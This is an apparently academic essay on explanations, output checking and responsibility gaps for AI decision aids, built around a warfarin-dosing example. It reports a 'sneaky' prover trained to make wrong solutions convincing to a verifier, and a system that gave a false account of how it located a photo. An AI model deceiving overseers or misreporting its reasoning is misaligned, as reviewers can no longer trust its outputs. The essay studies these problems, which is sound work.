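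Karlan and Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right. Babic and Cohen, in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, object that current explanations often cannot guide anyone's actions, which was much of the point of demanding them. Huang and Grote have a related worry about a popular kind of explanation, which describes what would have changed the outcome. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. This may help her plan, but if the bank refused her because a clerk recorded a debt she never had, it won't reveal the error. Huang and Grote suggest letting applicants ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions.

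Lazar is more concerned with power. On his account, those who hold power must be able to explain its use to the political community, so that reasonably competent members can tell whether it is legitimate. A dosing system involves a choice about how many extra bleeds to risk to prevent a clot. Even if every patient were happy with her dose, the public could ask who made that choice and why. The pharmacist probably can't answer, because that information is in neither the signature nor the chart. The hospital and the supplier therefore have to answer.

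Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the demand for explanation should apply to decisions instead of systems, because the need for an explanation comes from the harm a decision could do. Refusing a loan requires an explanation whether a person or a program made the decision, but sorting holiday photographs does not. The catch is that an explanation is useful only if we already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision. Robbins says that if we know that, we can write the rules down and automate the decision without machine learning.

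This problem is less serious than it looks, because people can often recognise good considerations without being able to list them all in advance or say how much each should count. The pharmacist may know that an antibiotic matters but not whether to reduce the dose by 1 mg or 2 mg. A program could estimate the reduction from thousands of past patients and still report a reason that she can assess.

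The argument that bears most directly on signing off on an AI system's outputs comes from Kevin Baum and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Starting from the awareness condition on responsibility, they argue that someone who disagrees with a system's recommendation must know the reasons for it to tell whether the system has noticed something she missed or made a mistake. Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, add that if she endorses the recommendation anyway, the only reason she can give is that the AI said so. In their view, she is then acting as the system's instrument.

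A system's record can be much worse when it disagrees with the pharmacist than it is overall. This is a problem for a defender of tested records, who would reply that she should simply follow whichever of the two has the better record. Suppose the system gets 99 doses in 100 right, the pharmacist working alone gets 98 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 10,000 doses they will disagree about 300 times, and the system will be right in about 200 of those cases, or two-thirds of them, compared with 99% overall. To do better than always following the system, she needs a way to tell those 200 cases from the other 100. A reason she can check might provide one, and so might an accurate statement of how confident the system is in each dose.

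### Buijsman's argument from outcomes

Vredenburgh and Lazar would object to unexplained decisions even if explanations made no difference to results. Buijsman accepts their concerns but also makes an argument based only on results, as London does in defending opaque systems. Patients receive what the pharmacist signs, which may differ from what the system proposed. In experiments, people have both ignored systems that performed better than they did and followed bad advice. A good explanation could reduce both errors by making an output easier to check.

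Buijsman also argues that reasons matter after a mistake. People who appeal against a decision sometimes accept the facts but dispute the reasoning, so they need to know what it was. Those who run the system also need to know why it went wrong to prevent the same mistake from happening again. If the system that cut doses because requests came from the surgical ward reported that reason, the first pharmacist to read it could raise the alarm. With only the results, the hospital would have to collect enough low doses to notice a pattern and then think of comparing wards.

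Some mistakes are easy to diagnose from outside. Engineers could guess why Tesla's software mistook the moon for a traffic light, since both are round and yellowish. Buijsman expects most mistakes to be subtler. He also admits that hoping for precise repairs may be partly wishful, because engineers have few ways to change a neural network besides retraining it on different data. Researchers have begun to isolate parts of networks that cause particular behaviour, but changing those parts can have unintended effects.

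This argument is about results, so Buijsman says it gives no reason to reject an opaque system that still produces better decisions once we count misplaced reliance and uncorrected mistakes. He also acknowledges that most explanation methods tested so far have done little to improve people's decisions. He thinks these methods failed to make the systems understandable, so the tests are little evidence of what real understanding would achieve. He may be right, but his case then rests on a few studies that used explanations designed for the task, and on the general usefulness of reasons in human affairs.

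### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, proposed a more direct remedy in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). She argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use a model that a person can read in full, so that the model itself is the explanation.

Doctors already use models of this kind. HAS-BLED, which Ron Pisters and colleagues published in 2010, estimates the risk of a major bleed in patients who take drugs such as warfarin for an irregular heartbeat. A doctor adds up the points:

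| Fact about the patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure above 160 | 1 |
| Abnormal kidney function | 1 |
| Abnormal liver function | 1 |
| Previous stroke | 1 |
| Previous major bleed, or a tendency to bleed | 1 |
| Unstable INR | 1 |
| Age over 65 | 1 |
| Drugs that promote bleeding, such as aspirin | 1 |
| Heavy drinking | 1 |

A HAS-BLED score of 3 or more means high risk. In the original study, about 2 in 100 patients with a score of 2 had a major bleed within a year, compared with about 4 in 100 of those with a score of 3. A woman of 70 who takes aspirin and has bled before scores 3. If the bleed on her record was actually another patient's, her daughter can point this out and anyone can recalculate the score. People designed HAS-BLED by hand, whereas Rudin and her colleagues write programs that search large sets of data for short rules and point scores that predict well.

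Rudin argues that such rules need not be less accurate, at least when the data come as a table of meaningful facts, such as ages and test results. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and explainability a myth, although DARPA, the American defence research agency, described an inherent tension between the two when it launched its explainable AI programme in 2016. One of her examples is a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences, which predicted whether defendants would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial program that American courts have used. Buijsman cites four studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Rudin adds that a readable model can end up more accurate, because people who understand its results can improve the data and try again.

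This evidence is encouraging for warfarin, where the inputs are mostly facts of this kind. It is weaker for images and free text. Some researchers have made image classifiers more readable with little loss of accuracy, but nobody has built a readable model that can do what a language model does with ten pages of clinical notes. Rudin would require whoever wants the black box to show that no readable model does as well. If the best readable model is even half a percentage point less accurate, the hospital will give 50 more wrong doses a year by using it, and London's objection applies again.

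Readability also doesn't ensure that the reasons are good. Anyone can see that HAS-BLED gives a point for age over 65, but it takes medical evidence to show that it should. And a point score with 200 rows would be no easier to follow than many black boxes.

### The laboratory test

Doctors act every day on laboratory tests that they couldn't explain. The pharmacist adjusts warfarin by the INR, though she may not know how the laboratory's machine measures clotting. She trusts it because the laboratory is competent and the machine has a good record. If those reasons are enough for her to rely on the INR, why are they not enough for the dose?

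Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, makes a similar point about people with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a patient's brain scans. She highlights the amyloid plaques and says that she trained on thousands of such scans and that all her past classifications have been highly accurate. Peters thinks these are strong reasons to accept her diagnosis, and that an opaque system combined with an explanation program could in principle offer reasons too. However, her training and past accuracy are reasons to trust her as a source, and only the plaques concern this patient.

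The comparison with the INR leaves out the pharmacist's own reasoning. She can tell the daughter that the INR was 3.8, that it should be between 2 and 3, and that she lowered the dose because the blood was clotting too slowly. The machine gave her one fact, and she worked out the dose from it. When a system proposes the dose, she has to trust it for all the reasoning too. She can also have the laboratory repeat a surprising INR on a fresh sample, whereas rerunning the program on the same chart may just repeat its mistake.

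Sometimes, though, a person supplies the conclusion. A junior pharmacist may give 3 mg because a haematologist told her to, and few would say she acted irresponsibly. But the daughter can ask the haematologist, who can be expected to have reasons. With an opaque system, she may end up asking a supplier who has only the test results. The objection therefore succeeds for facts that go into a decision, and for advice from someone who can answer questions about it. I think most people would agree that it also succeeds when a patient only wants whatever works.

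### Whether we ask more of machines than of people

The reasons the haematologist gives may not be the ones she acted on, either. John Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, point out that people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. We let a judge explain a decision by what she believed and wanted to achieve, without asking for an account of what happened in her brain. In their view, rejecting an AI system because we cannot trace its inner workings would hold it to a higher standard than we apply to ourselves.

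Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, reply that a higher standard is sometimes right, citing automated transport as an example. One might give several reasons. We know roughly how people go wrong, because we are people, and a pharmacist who understands the effect of one antibiotic is unlikely to be baffled by another. We have much less basis for predicting how a neural network will extend what it has learned. Engineers can also examine and alter a program in ways that nobody could or should examine and alter a judge, and 500 hospitals may be using the same program. Vredenburgh thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, partly because some explanations of algorithms take little effort to produce.

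Zerilli and colleagues are right that it would be unreasonable to demand a complete causal history from a machine when we never get one from a person. The fair standard for both is that a stated reason should let us predict what the person or system will do in similar cases. When the haematologist says that she cut the dose because of the antibiotic, we expect her to raise it again when the course ends, and we can hold her to that. A system that outputs the same sentence may not raise the dose, so we needn't accept the explanation from it just because we would accept it from her. It may take more evidence to show that a machine meets the standard.

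### Explaining to someone who knows less

A true reason doesn't help a listener who cannot follow it. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how an explanation can fail even between honest people who want it to succeed. The model represents a person's knowledge as a network of linked concepts. To explain an idea, the explainer must find a concept the listener already has and build a path from it to the new one. For example, a doctor might understand a program that averages the results of many decision trees if an engineer compared it to seeking several second opinions. But the engineer may start with the mathematics and run out of time before thinking of the comparison.

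In the model, the explainer tries concepts one at a time until one of them is familiar to the listener. If the explainer has N concepts and shares K of them with the listener, the expected number of attempts is

N / (K + 1).

An explainer with 300 concepts, of which the listener shares 9, needs 30 attempts on average to find a shared one. An explainer with 3,000 concepts and the same 9 in common needs 300. So a more knowledgeable explainer can find it harder to reach the listener. Each failure also suggests that the two have less in common. If every amount of overlap seems equally likely to them at the start, the first attempt has a one in two chance of success, but after it fails, the second has only about a one in three chance. Eventually another attempt isn't worth the time, and it is rational to give up even though a shared concept exists.

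The result depends on the shared knowledge staying the same while the explainer's knowledge grows. If both grow tenfold, to 3,000 concepts for the explainer and 90 shared, the expected number of attempts is only 33. The explainer also searches without knowing which concepts the listener knows. A real pharmacist would ask the daughter what she already understood, and a language model could do the same. In other respects, this model of explanation makes explaining easier than it really is. Every concept in the explainer's network is linked to every other, and the listener accepts any path from a familiar concept, however long. Truong and colleagues conclude that people will sometimes have to trust AI systems without an explanation, and that developers should build up verifiable records of reliability in particular fields.

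This is less of a problem for the pharmacist, who knows far more about dosing than the daughter does. The system could give her its reasons in terms of INR values and drug interactions, and she could explain them in words the daughter understands. Vredenburgh's free experts would do the same for people dealing with a bank or a welfare office.

### Approximate explanations in medicine

Many medical systems are opaque, and hospitals that want reasons from them must rely on programs such as LIME that approximate the system after the fact. Rudin argues that these explanations must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the system completely would equal the system, and we could use the explanation alone. Suppose a system proposes 10,000 doses, and a simple set of rules meant to explain it gives the same dose 90% of the time. The rules cannot explain the other 1,000 doses. The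 hospital can detect those cases by comparing the two results, but it is harder to detect cases where the rules arrive at the same dose for a different reason.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that such explanations can be useful even though they are approximate. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and a doctor may likewise learn from a rough account of how a system's output changes with its input. If she can predict that a worse kidney result will lower the proposed dose, she has some understanding of the system and can notice when it departs from that pattern. The paper also cites an experiment in which radiologists made better decisions when the system highlighted the parts of an X-ray that had influenced its output.

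They add that a doctor can combine an approximate explanation with information about who built the system, how they tested it and where it tends to fail. This helps, but it doesn't remove the risk that an explanation will reassure people without informing them. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which explanations looked reassuring even for untrained models. They reply that human explanations can also mislead, and that a hospital can reduce the danger, for example by showing several explanations instead of one.

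They recognise that a good justification need not be the real reason for a decision. In their example, a manager rejects a proposal because it might change his own job, but says there is no money for it. If there really is no money, the justification is sound, but he would still reject the proposal if someone found the money. An approximate explanation has the same defect if it names the antibiotic when the system was responding to the ward. It still gives the pharmacist something to look up, and if the chart and her own knowledge support it, she has a reason she can give the daughter.

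## The view that people should check the output, not the system

On this view, a signer who can verify an answer needs neither the system's record nor its reasoning. If the pharmacist finds the antibiotic on the chart and works out for herself that about 3 mg is right, she can sign even if the system has a poor record and actually based its answer on the patient's ward. Similarly, someone who finds a number on a slip of paper can try it on a safe without knowing who wrote it or why.

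How well a person can answer for a system's outputs by checking them depends on how hard they are to check and how many she has to check in a day.

### Explanations as aids to checking

An account of how a system reached its answer may help engineers debug it, but *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful to a person deciding a single case only to the extent that it helps her verify the answer. Checking the answer with the explanation must therefore take less work than solving the problem without it. In the paper's maze example, if an AI system outputs only that the maze has a way through, a person must solve the maze to check. If the system also draws the route, she can see in seconds whether the line crosses a wall.

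Computer scientists call evidence of this kind a certificate. Finding a way to colour a large map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match can take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border once.

A certificate can prove less than it seems to. If a route drawn through a maze crosses a wall, that route fails, but the maze may still have another way through. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a valid route to one exit doesn't show that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest route to each exit would be enough, but a person would have to trust that each route was the shortest.

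Fok and Weld sorted 29 published experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. In all five where it did, people working with the system did better than either the people or the system alone. In the other 24, explanations never clearly produced that result. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, and five experiments is a small sample.

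They also hold that an explanation need not describe how the system reached its answer. But a signer can ignore the system's record only if her check catches every error. If the system gets a share e of its doses wrong, and she catches a share c of the wrong ones, the share that reaches patients is

e × (1 − c).

Suppose the person checking a system's doses catches nine in ten of its errors. Of the 10,000 doses she signs in a year, 10 will be wrong if the system gets 1 dose in 100 wrong, and 100 will be wrong if it gets 1 in 10 wrong. To know how many wrong doses she is signing, she needs to know how often the system is wrong as well as how often she catches its errors.

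### Outputs that are easier and harder to check

Checks come closest to catching every error in mathematics, and they get weaker from there:

| Output | How a person can check it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Run proof-checking software | The proof may establish something other than what people meant |
| Code with tests | Run the tests | The code may fail on inputs that the tests leave out |
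| Claim with a quoted source | Find the passage in the source | The source may be mistaken, or others may contradict it |
| Diagnosis | Compare it with the patient's findings and order more tests | Another illness may fit the same findings |
| Long-range forecast | Check the data and the arithmetic | Events may turn out differently however good the work was |

A software test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A dose calculator could pass a hundred tests even if none of them included a patient whose weight was missing from the record. If an AI system wrote both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

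Quoting a source works well when one passage can settle a claim, and badly when checking the claim requires reading more widely. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that gives his birthplace. In another, a system wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, although the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Checking a court filing involves both kinds of claim. A lawyer can look up each cited case in minutes, but she may have to do the research again to find out whether the filing omits a contrary ruling.

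A diagnosis is harder to check because many illnesses cause the same symptoms, and confirming one may take a biopsy or weeks of waiting. The pharmacist can check the facts behind a warfarin dose at once, but only a blood test after the patient has taken it will show whether it brought the INR into range. A hospital using a forecast of how many people will take warfarin in 2045 would have to act on it long before anyone knew whether it was right.

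People can sometimes make an output easier to check by asking for it in a different form. The computer scientist Michael Berthold recommends asking for steps people can rerun, such as the database query behind a chart, instead of an explanation in words. He describes an AI system that correctly identified the location of a photograph and said it had used the light and the visible objects. But according to the logs, it had read the location from data stored in the image file.

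### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The author writes the definitions, the statement to be proved and the steps of the argument. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. The proof is therefore a certificate, like the drawn route. Nobody needs to know how the author found it or how often the author is wrong, so a proof from an unreliable AI system is as good as one from a great mathematician, provided that Lean accepts it. People do have to trust the checking program, but all Lean users rely on the same one and can examine it.

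They also have to read the statement that was proved. Suppose the supplier of the dosing system proves in Lean that its program never proposes a dose above 10. If the program counts in 5 mg tablets, it could still propose 50 mg, even though the proof may be flawless. Or suppose the supplier proves that every dose is safe for patients whose INR is both below 2 and above 3. Lean would accept this too, because there are no such patients. Lean cannot detect either mistake, because neither is an error of logic. Someone who knows both Lean and warfarin must compare the formal statement and its definitions with what the hospital wanted to know. That usually takes much less time than reading the whole proof, but it requires rare expertise.

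On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others. Lean rejects any proof with a step that fails this way.

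Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

Once readers have checked the statement of a result that Lean has verified, they can accept the result without knowing how often OpenAI's model makes mistakes. For the other results, they need a specialist's review or some idea of the model's record. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. If it wrote convincing but wrong proofs for many of those problems, readers have more reason to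 doubt the manuscripts that Lean hasn't checked. Sutherland expects most of these manuscripts to be right or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Even a perfect check doesn't ensure that anyone understands the result. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports the view of an independent group of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI that people still need to understand machine-made arguments and someone must still take responsibility for what is published. A mathematician could vouch for the truth of a Lean-checked theorem and still be unable to tell a student why it is true. That may be acceptable for a theorem, but Vredenburgh and Lazar would object to a loan refusal if the person answering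 for it could not explain why it was correct.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

Few outputs can be written in Lean, so researchers have also tried to train models to write ordinary solutions that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used school mathematics problems with known answers and first trained a language model only to get the answers right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

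Kirchner and colleagues then had the model, which they called the prover, write for a much smaller model, the verifier. In most of the experiments they describe, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. The training ran in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
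3. A new verifier trains on a mixture that includes these solutions, and the process repeats.

The ideal outcome would satisfy two conditions. Completeness means that the helpful prover always writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even when a prover of the same kind is trying to fool it. The researchers tried only to approximate both. Someone signing off on answers wastes time when completeness fails, but takes responsibility for a wrong answer when soundness fails.

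Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they could judge them as well as they had judged the original model's, and the prover solved substantially more problems than the original model. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for right answers, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder for people to spot, although the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

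The method worked poorly when the verifier was ten times smaller still, and when it was as large as the prover. It also depended on knowing the right answers during training, which is easy for school mathematics but much harder for questions about warfarin.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) follows the 2024 paper's suggestion to separate finding an answer from showing that it is right. One model solves the problem, and a second, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. The first model does not change, so it loses no accuracy. The rewritten solutions looked more legible, but the researchers left tests with people for later work, so nobody yet knows how much the method would help a person who has to sign off on the output.

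### The limits of human review

Better solutions take less time to check, but AI systems can also produce many more of them. If each of OpenAI's 372 families has one main result, about 216 of those results had no Lean version. If a specialist needed a 40-hour week to check each one, she would need more than four years to check them all. The model used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result. When OpenAI released ten earlier results in the summer, their repository included Lean versions (Willison, 2026).

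The best workplace evidence comes from software. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts it. The data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

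The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People were still reviewing more pull requests than before. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If the percentages apply to those dates, the number that people looked at rose from 89 to about 211, while the number that nobody looked at rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

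The software did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that their measures miss many defects and any damage that makes the code harder to maintain. They estimated AI's effect on output by comparing developers before and after each began using it, but the review figures only describe changes at one company, which was unusually keen on AI. Still, if its software did stay good, human checks cannot be the whole reason, because people were no longer checking about a third of it.

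AI reviewers can do some of the checking. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers with the help of 45 scientists. About 82% of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, while two human reviewers did so 3.4% of the time. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a second person would.

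AI has also made a shortcut that busy reviewers relied on less reliable. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, observes that reviewers of academic papers used to treat clear prose as a sign of clear thought, which was fairly harmless while good writing took effort. A pharmacist who gives less scrutiny to a well-written reason could be misled in the same way. She now has twelve minutes for each dose, but would have four if the hospital extended the system to other drugs and sent her 120 proposals a day instead of 40.

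### Giving the system a different job

Buijsman would avoid asking people to approve or reject an opaque system's answers at all. He would give the system work that supports a decision but leaves a person able to explain it without mentioning the system. He gives three examples:

- Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. One system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best narrow them down. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results, which she understands.
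- In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system read each mammogram independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either flagged a possible cancer, the woman went for further tests. The arrangement detected more cancers and saved radiologists' time.
- A health insurer has a system score its claims. It pays those with high scores automatically and checks a sample of them. An employee judges every other claim without help from AI, so a person can explain each rejection.

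Each arrangement leaves some cases or possibilities that no person examines. With sepsis, these are the tests the system fails to suggest. A doctor can explain from the results in front of her why she ruled out sepsis, but if she relied on the system's list, she may be unable to explain why she never ordered the test that would have revealed it. Buijsman's argument assumes that doctors remain good at choosing tests. A hospital could check this by asking doctors to write their own list of tests for some patients before seeing the system's.

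In the breast cancer trial, a radiologist still looked at every woman's images, but no second radiologist was there to catch a tumour the first one overlooked. If the system also misses the tumour, the woman gets an all-clear that rests partly on an opaque system having flagged nothing. To defend that all-clear, the hospital still needs test evidence that the system misses few cancers.

The insurer needs one too, as Buijsman accepts for the payments it automates. Suppose it pays 100,000 claims automatically, checks a random 300 and finds no mistakes. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the payments, or 1,000 claims, could still be mistaken. Buijsman reasons that nobody needs to contest a payment. That is true of the person who receives it, but other customers may pay for the mistakes through higher premiums, and someone who learns which claims score well could submit false ones. The scores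 also determine who has to wait for an employee. If claims from one group of patients regularly score too low, each patient may get a fair hearing but still wait weeks longer than others, and no employee can explain why.

The insurer can automate payments because a mistaken payment does the claimant no harm. The hospital has no equally safe decision to automate, because a dose that is too high or too low can harm the patient. It could still have the system look for missing kidney results and recent changes in medication, and let the pharmacist set the dose. Or she and the system could work out every dose independently, as two readers do with a mammogram. If she is right 98% of the time and the system 99%, they would disagree on about 300 of the year's 10,000 doses. That is slightly more than one each working day, which leaves time for a careful second look. If their mistakes are unrelated,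 both will be wrong on only about 2 doses a year, though nobody will notice the mistake when their wrong answers match. But she has to work out every dose before she sees the system's answer, so this makes dosing safer without saving her time.

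## The view that a human signature cannot carry the responsibility

A hospital that bought a dosing system to save time will probably ask its pharmacist to read and sign the system's proposals rather than work out every dose herself. The sceptics hold that her signature then shows whom to blame but does not make it fair to blame her.

### Harms that nobody could foresee

We usually hold people responsible for a machine because they control it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, describes how control passes from maker to user. The maker states in the instructions what the machine will do, and anyone who uses it on those terms accepts responsibility for the result. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is at fault, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

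Machines that keep learning in use break this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator that learns the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The owner gave no order that caused this. The maker could not have predicted it, because the elevator had changed its own settings since the sale. It wasn't exactly a defect either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, in which we cannot fairly hold anybody responsible because nobody had enough control.

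He thinks a good record doesn't close the responsibility gap. He writes in a footnote that even if 97% of elevators run close to their best performance, this doesn't rule out errors or settle who is responsible for one. But whoever installs the elevator knows from that figure what risk they are imposing on other people, and we often hold people responsible for risks they took knowingly.

In another footnote, Matthias rejects the idea that an expert could verify every output and take responsibility for it, because if we had enough experts for that, nobody would need the machine. That doesn't follow, since checking a route through a maze takes far less work than finding one. His argument is stronger for warfarin, where a thorough check may take the pharmacist nearly as long as working out the dose.

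The argument is also weaker for a system that stops learning before the hospital installs it. A fixed-purpose classifier gives the same proposal for the same chart until the supplier updates it, and the hospital can test it in the meantime, though some of its errors will still be unexpected.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be guilty of a war crime if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed soldiers who had laid down their weapons. The programmers may not be to blame, because they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, or the aircraft may have learned to do so after they built it. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. The commanding officer could perhaps accept the risk of hitting the wrong people, as officers do when they fire artillery. Sparrow replies that the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less the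 officer controls whom it kills. Using such a weapon is then unfair either to its victims, who are owed someone responsible for their deaths, or to the officer who takes the blame.

Leaving the final decision to a person doesn't fully solve this. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but he relies on a label he has no time to check. The pharmacist is in the same position if the system both summarises the chart and proposes the dose. If the summary leaves out a new antibiotic, she may check a dose of 5 mg carefully against everything on her screen and still sign for too much.

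Sparrow concedes that the comparison with artillery may be close enough if a weapon is merely unpredictable. Dosing systems seem much more like artillery than like his aircraft. If a hospital installs a dosing system knowing that 1 dose in 100 is wrong, it has accepted that risk and can answer for it. But the managers accepted that risk, and the pharmacist may have had no say.

### The nearest person takes the blame

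People rarely conclude that an accident was nobody's fault. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that blame tends to fall on the person nearest the controls, even if that person controlled very little. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator takes the blame and the technology is protected.

In 1979 operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor, and part of its core melted. A valve had stuck open and was draining the cooling water, but the control room had no direct display of the water level, and the indirect reading was wrong. Managers had also kept the reactor running rather than shut it down to deal with a pipe that had given trouble for weeks. The headlines blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have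 been minor without human failures.

In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic and killed 228 people after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots reacted wrongly, and American news reports focused on them, although Airbus knew about the icing and had begun to replace the sensors. Pilots also lose skill and attention when a machine does most of the flying. Yet US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Certification rules count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set time to take over, so a failed handover after that counts as the pilot's failure alone.

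A case that was still open when Elish wrote ended in a similar way. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman crossing a road with her bicycle. The software misclassified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber's software was driving. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault, but that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's safety management and its supervision of drivers. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

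Elish chose her accidents to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often the pattern occurs. The operators also made real mistakes. Investigators found that the Uber driver had been looking at her phone. The press blamed the computer for the overdoses that the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients. By then, investigators had spent months on the causes, and the technician's only sign of a fault had been patients' reports of pain.

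Elish's comparison suggests that an operator is most exposed to blame when publicity is immediate and she had some sign of trouble. A pharmacist who signs for a wrong dose nearly always had one, because she had the chart. Afterwards, anyone who knows which of the 10,000 doses was wrong can find the antibiotic in that chart.

### Four gaps, and what an explanation does for each

Matthias worries that nobody is to blame, and Elish that the wrong person is. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, separate four forms of responsibility that AI can weaken:

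| Form of responsibility | What it involves | How a dosing system could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone deserves blame for a wrong | The pharmacist, the hospital and the supplier each have a good excuse for an avoidable bleed |
| Moral accountability | People can explain their reasons to one another | The pharmacist cannot tell the daughter why her mother is getting 3 mg |
| Public accountability | Public bodies can explain their conduct to the public | A public hospital cannot say how the system weighs bleeds against clots, because a private supplier decided |
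| Active responsibility | People recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | The engineers look only at accuracy and assume that someone else is watching for bleeds |

A true explanation of the dose could close the gap in moral accountability, but it would do less about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that experts may slowly work out why a system failed even though nobody could have predicted the failure. The public also would not learn from the explanation who decided how to weigh bleeds against clots, and it would not make an engineer watch for them.

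They argue that explanations aren't strictly necessary either. A manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour can be to blame for a crash because she knew that. The same applies to a hospital director who installs a dosing system that has no tested record. She can't use the fact that nobody understood the system as an excuse, because that was a reason to wait.

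Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour a condition called tracing. For anything important a system does, at least one person must know what the system can and cannot do, and understand that others may rightly hold her to account for what it does. The pharmacist meets this condition only if the hospital has told her about the system's record and known weaknesses, and has made clear what her signature commits her to.

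### Replies to the sceptics

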